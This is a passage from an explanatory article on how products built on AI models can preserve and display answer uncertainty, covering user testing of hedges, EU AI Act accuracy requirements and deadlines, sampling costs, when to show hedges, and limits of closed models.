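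The last stage needs people, who could read or hear the outputs, estimate the chance that the warranty lasts two years, and say what they would do next. If their average estimate is 85%, the product has failed to convey the doubt, even if the outputs still include the word "probably".

The five-step paraphrasing experiment by Belem and colleagues resembles part of this test because it compared each version with the original. The researchers also made 160 pairs of medical texts in which they raised, lowered or preserved certainty, and their judge for longer documents mostly identified the intended direction. But the paraphrasing chain did not include data fields, speech or human decisions.

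### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report accuracy for the system as a whole, but not for individual answers. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, help the organisation using the system interpret its output.

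A provider could meet the accuracy requirement with an overall figure, such as 91% on one test. Neither that figure nor a general notice that AI can make mistakes would show which answers were doubtful. An assistant that answers questions about boiler warranties would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

The original law set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text for the dates that apply to their systems.

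### Cost, excess hedging and closed models

Generating 10 or 20 answers to every question would be too expensive for many products. A cheaper method is to start with three samples and generate more only if they disagree. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, all three samples will agree in about 86% of cases. But if its answers split 60/40 between two options, the samples will still agree 28% of the time, and the product will miss the uncertainty. The product could reserve full sampling for claims where a mistake would be serious, and rely on the model's own hedges elsewhere.

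Keeping a record for every claim could also put too many hedges on the screen, but the product doesn't need to display every doubt it stores. A doubt is worth showing if the alternatives would lead the reader to act differently. If the boiler breaks down after 18 months, both warranty lengths lead to the same answer, so a hedge would only distract the owner.

Numbers can look more precise than they are. When six out of ten samples agree, the 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying rate of agreement runs from about 31% to 83%. That interval includes the 0.75 threshold, so another ten samples might have led the product to answer. The record should therefore keep the number of samples, and the screen should show "probably" rather than "60.0%". With an estimate this rough, asking a short question about the model number is also safer than relying on the exact threshold.

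Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities or hidden states, which rules out some of the better ways to carry uncertainty. The rest of the design can still work because it needs only text: repeated answers, hedges, and conflicting passages in the source. The main exception is Yu and colleagues' training method, which requires access to the model itself. Developers building on a closed model can measure and correct its uncertainty signal from outside, but they depend on the provider to improve the signal within the model.
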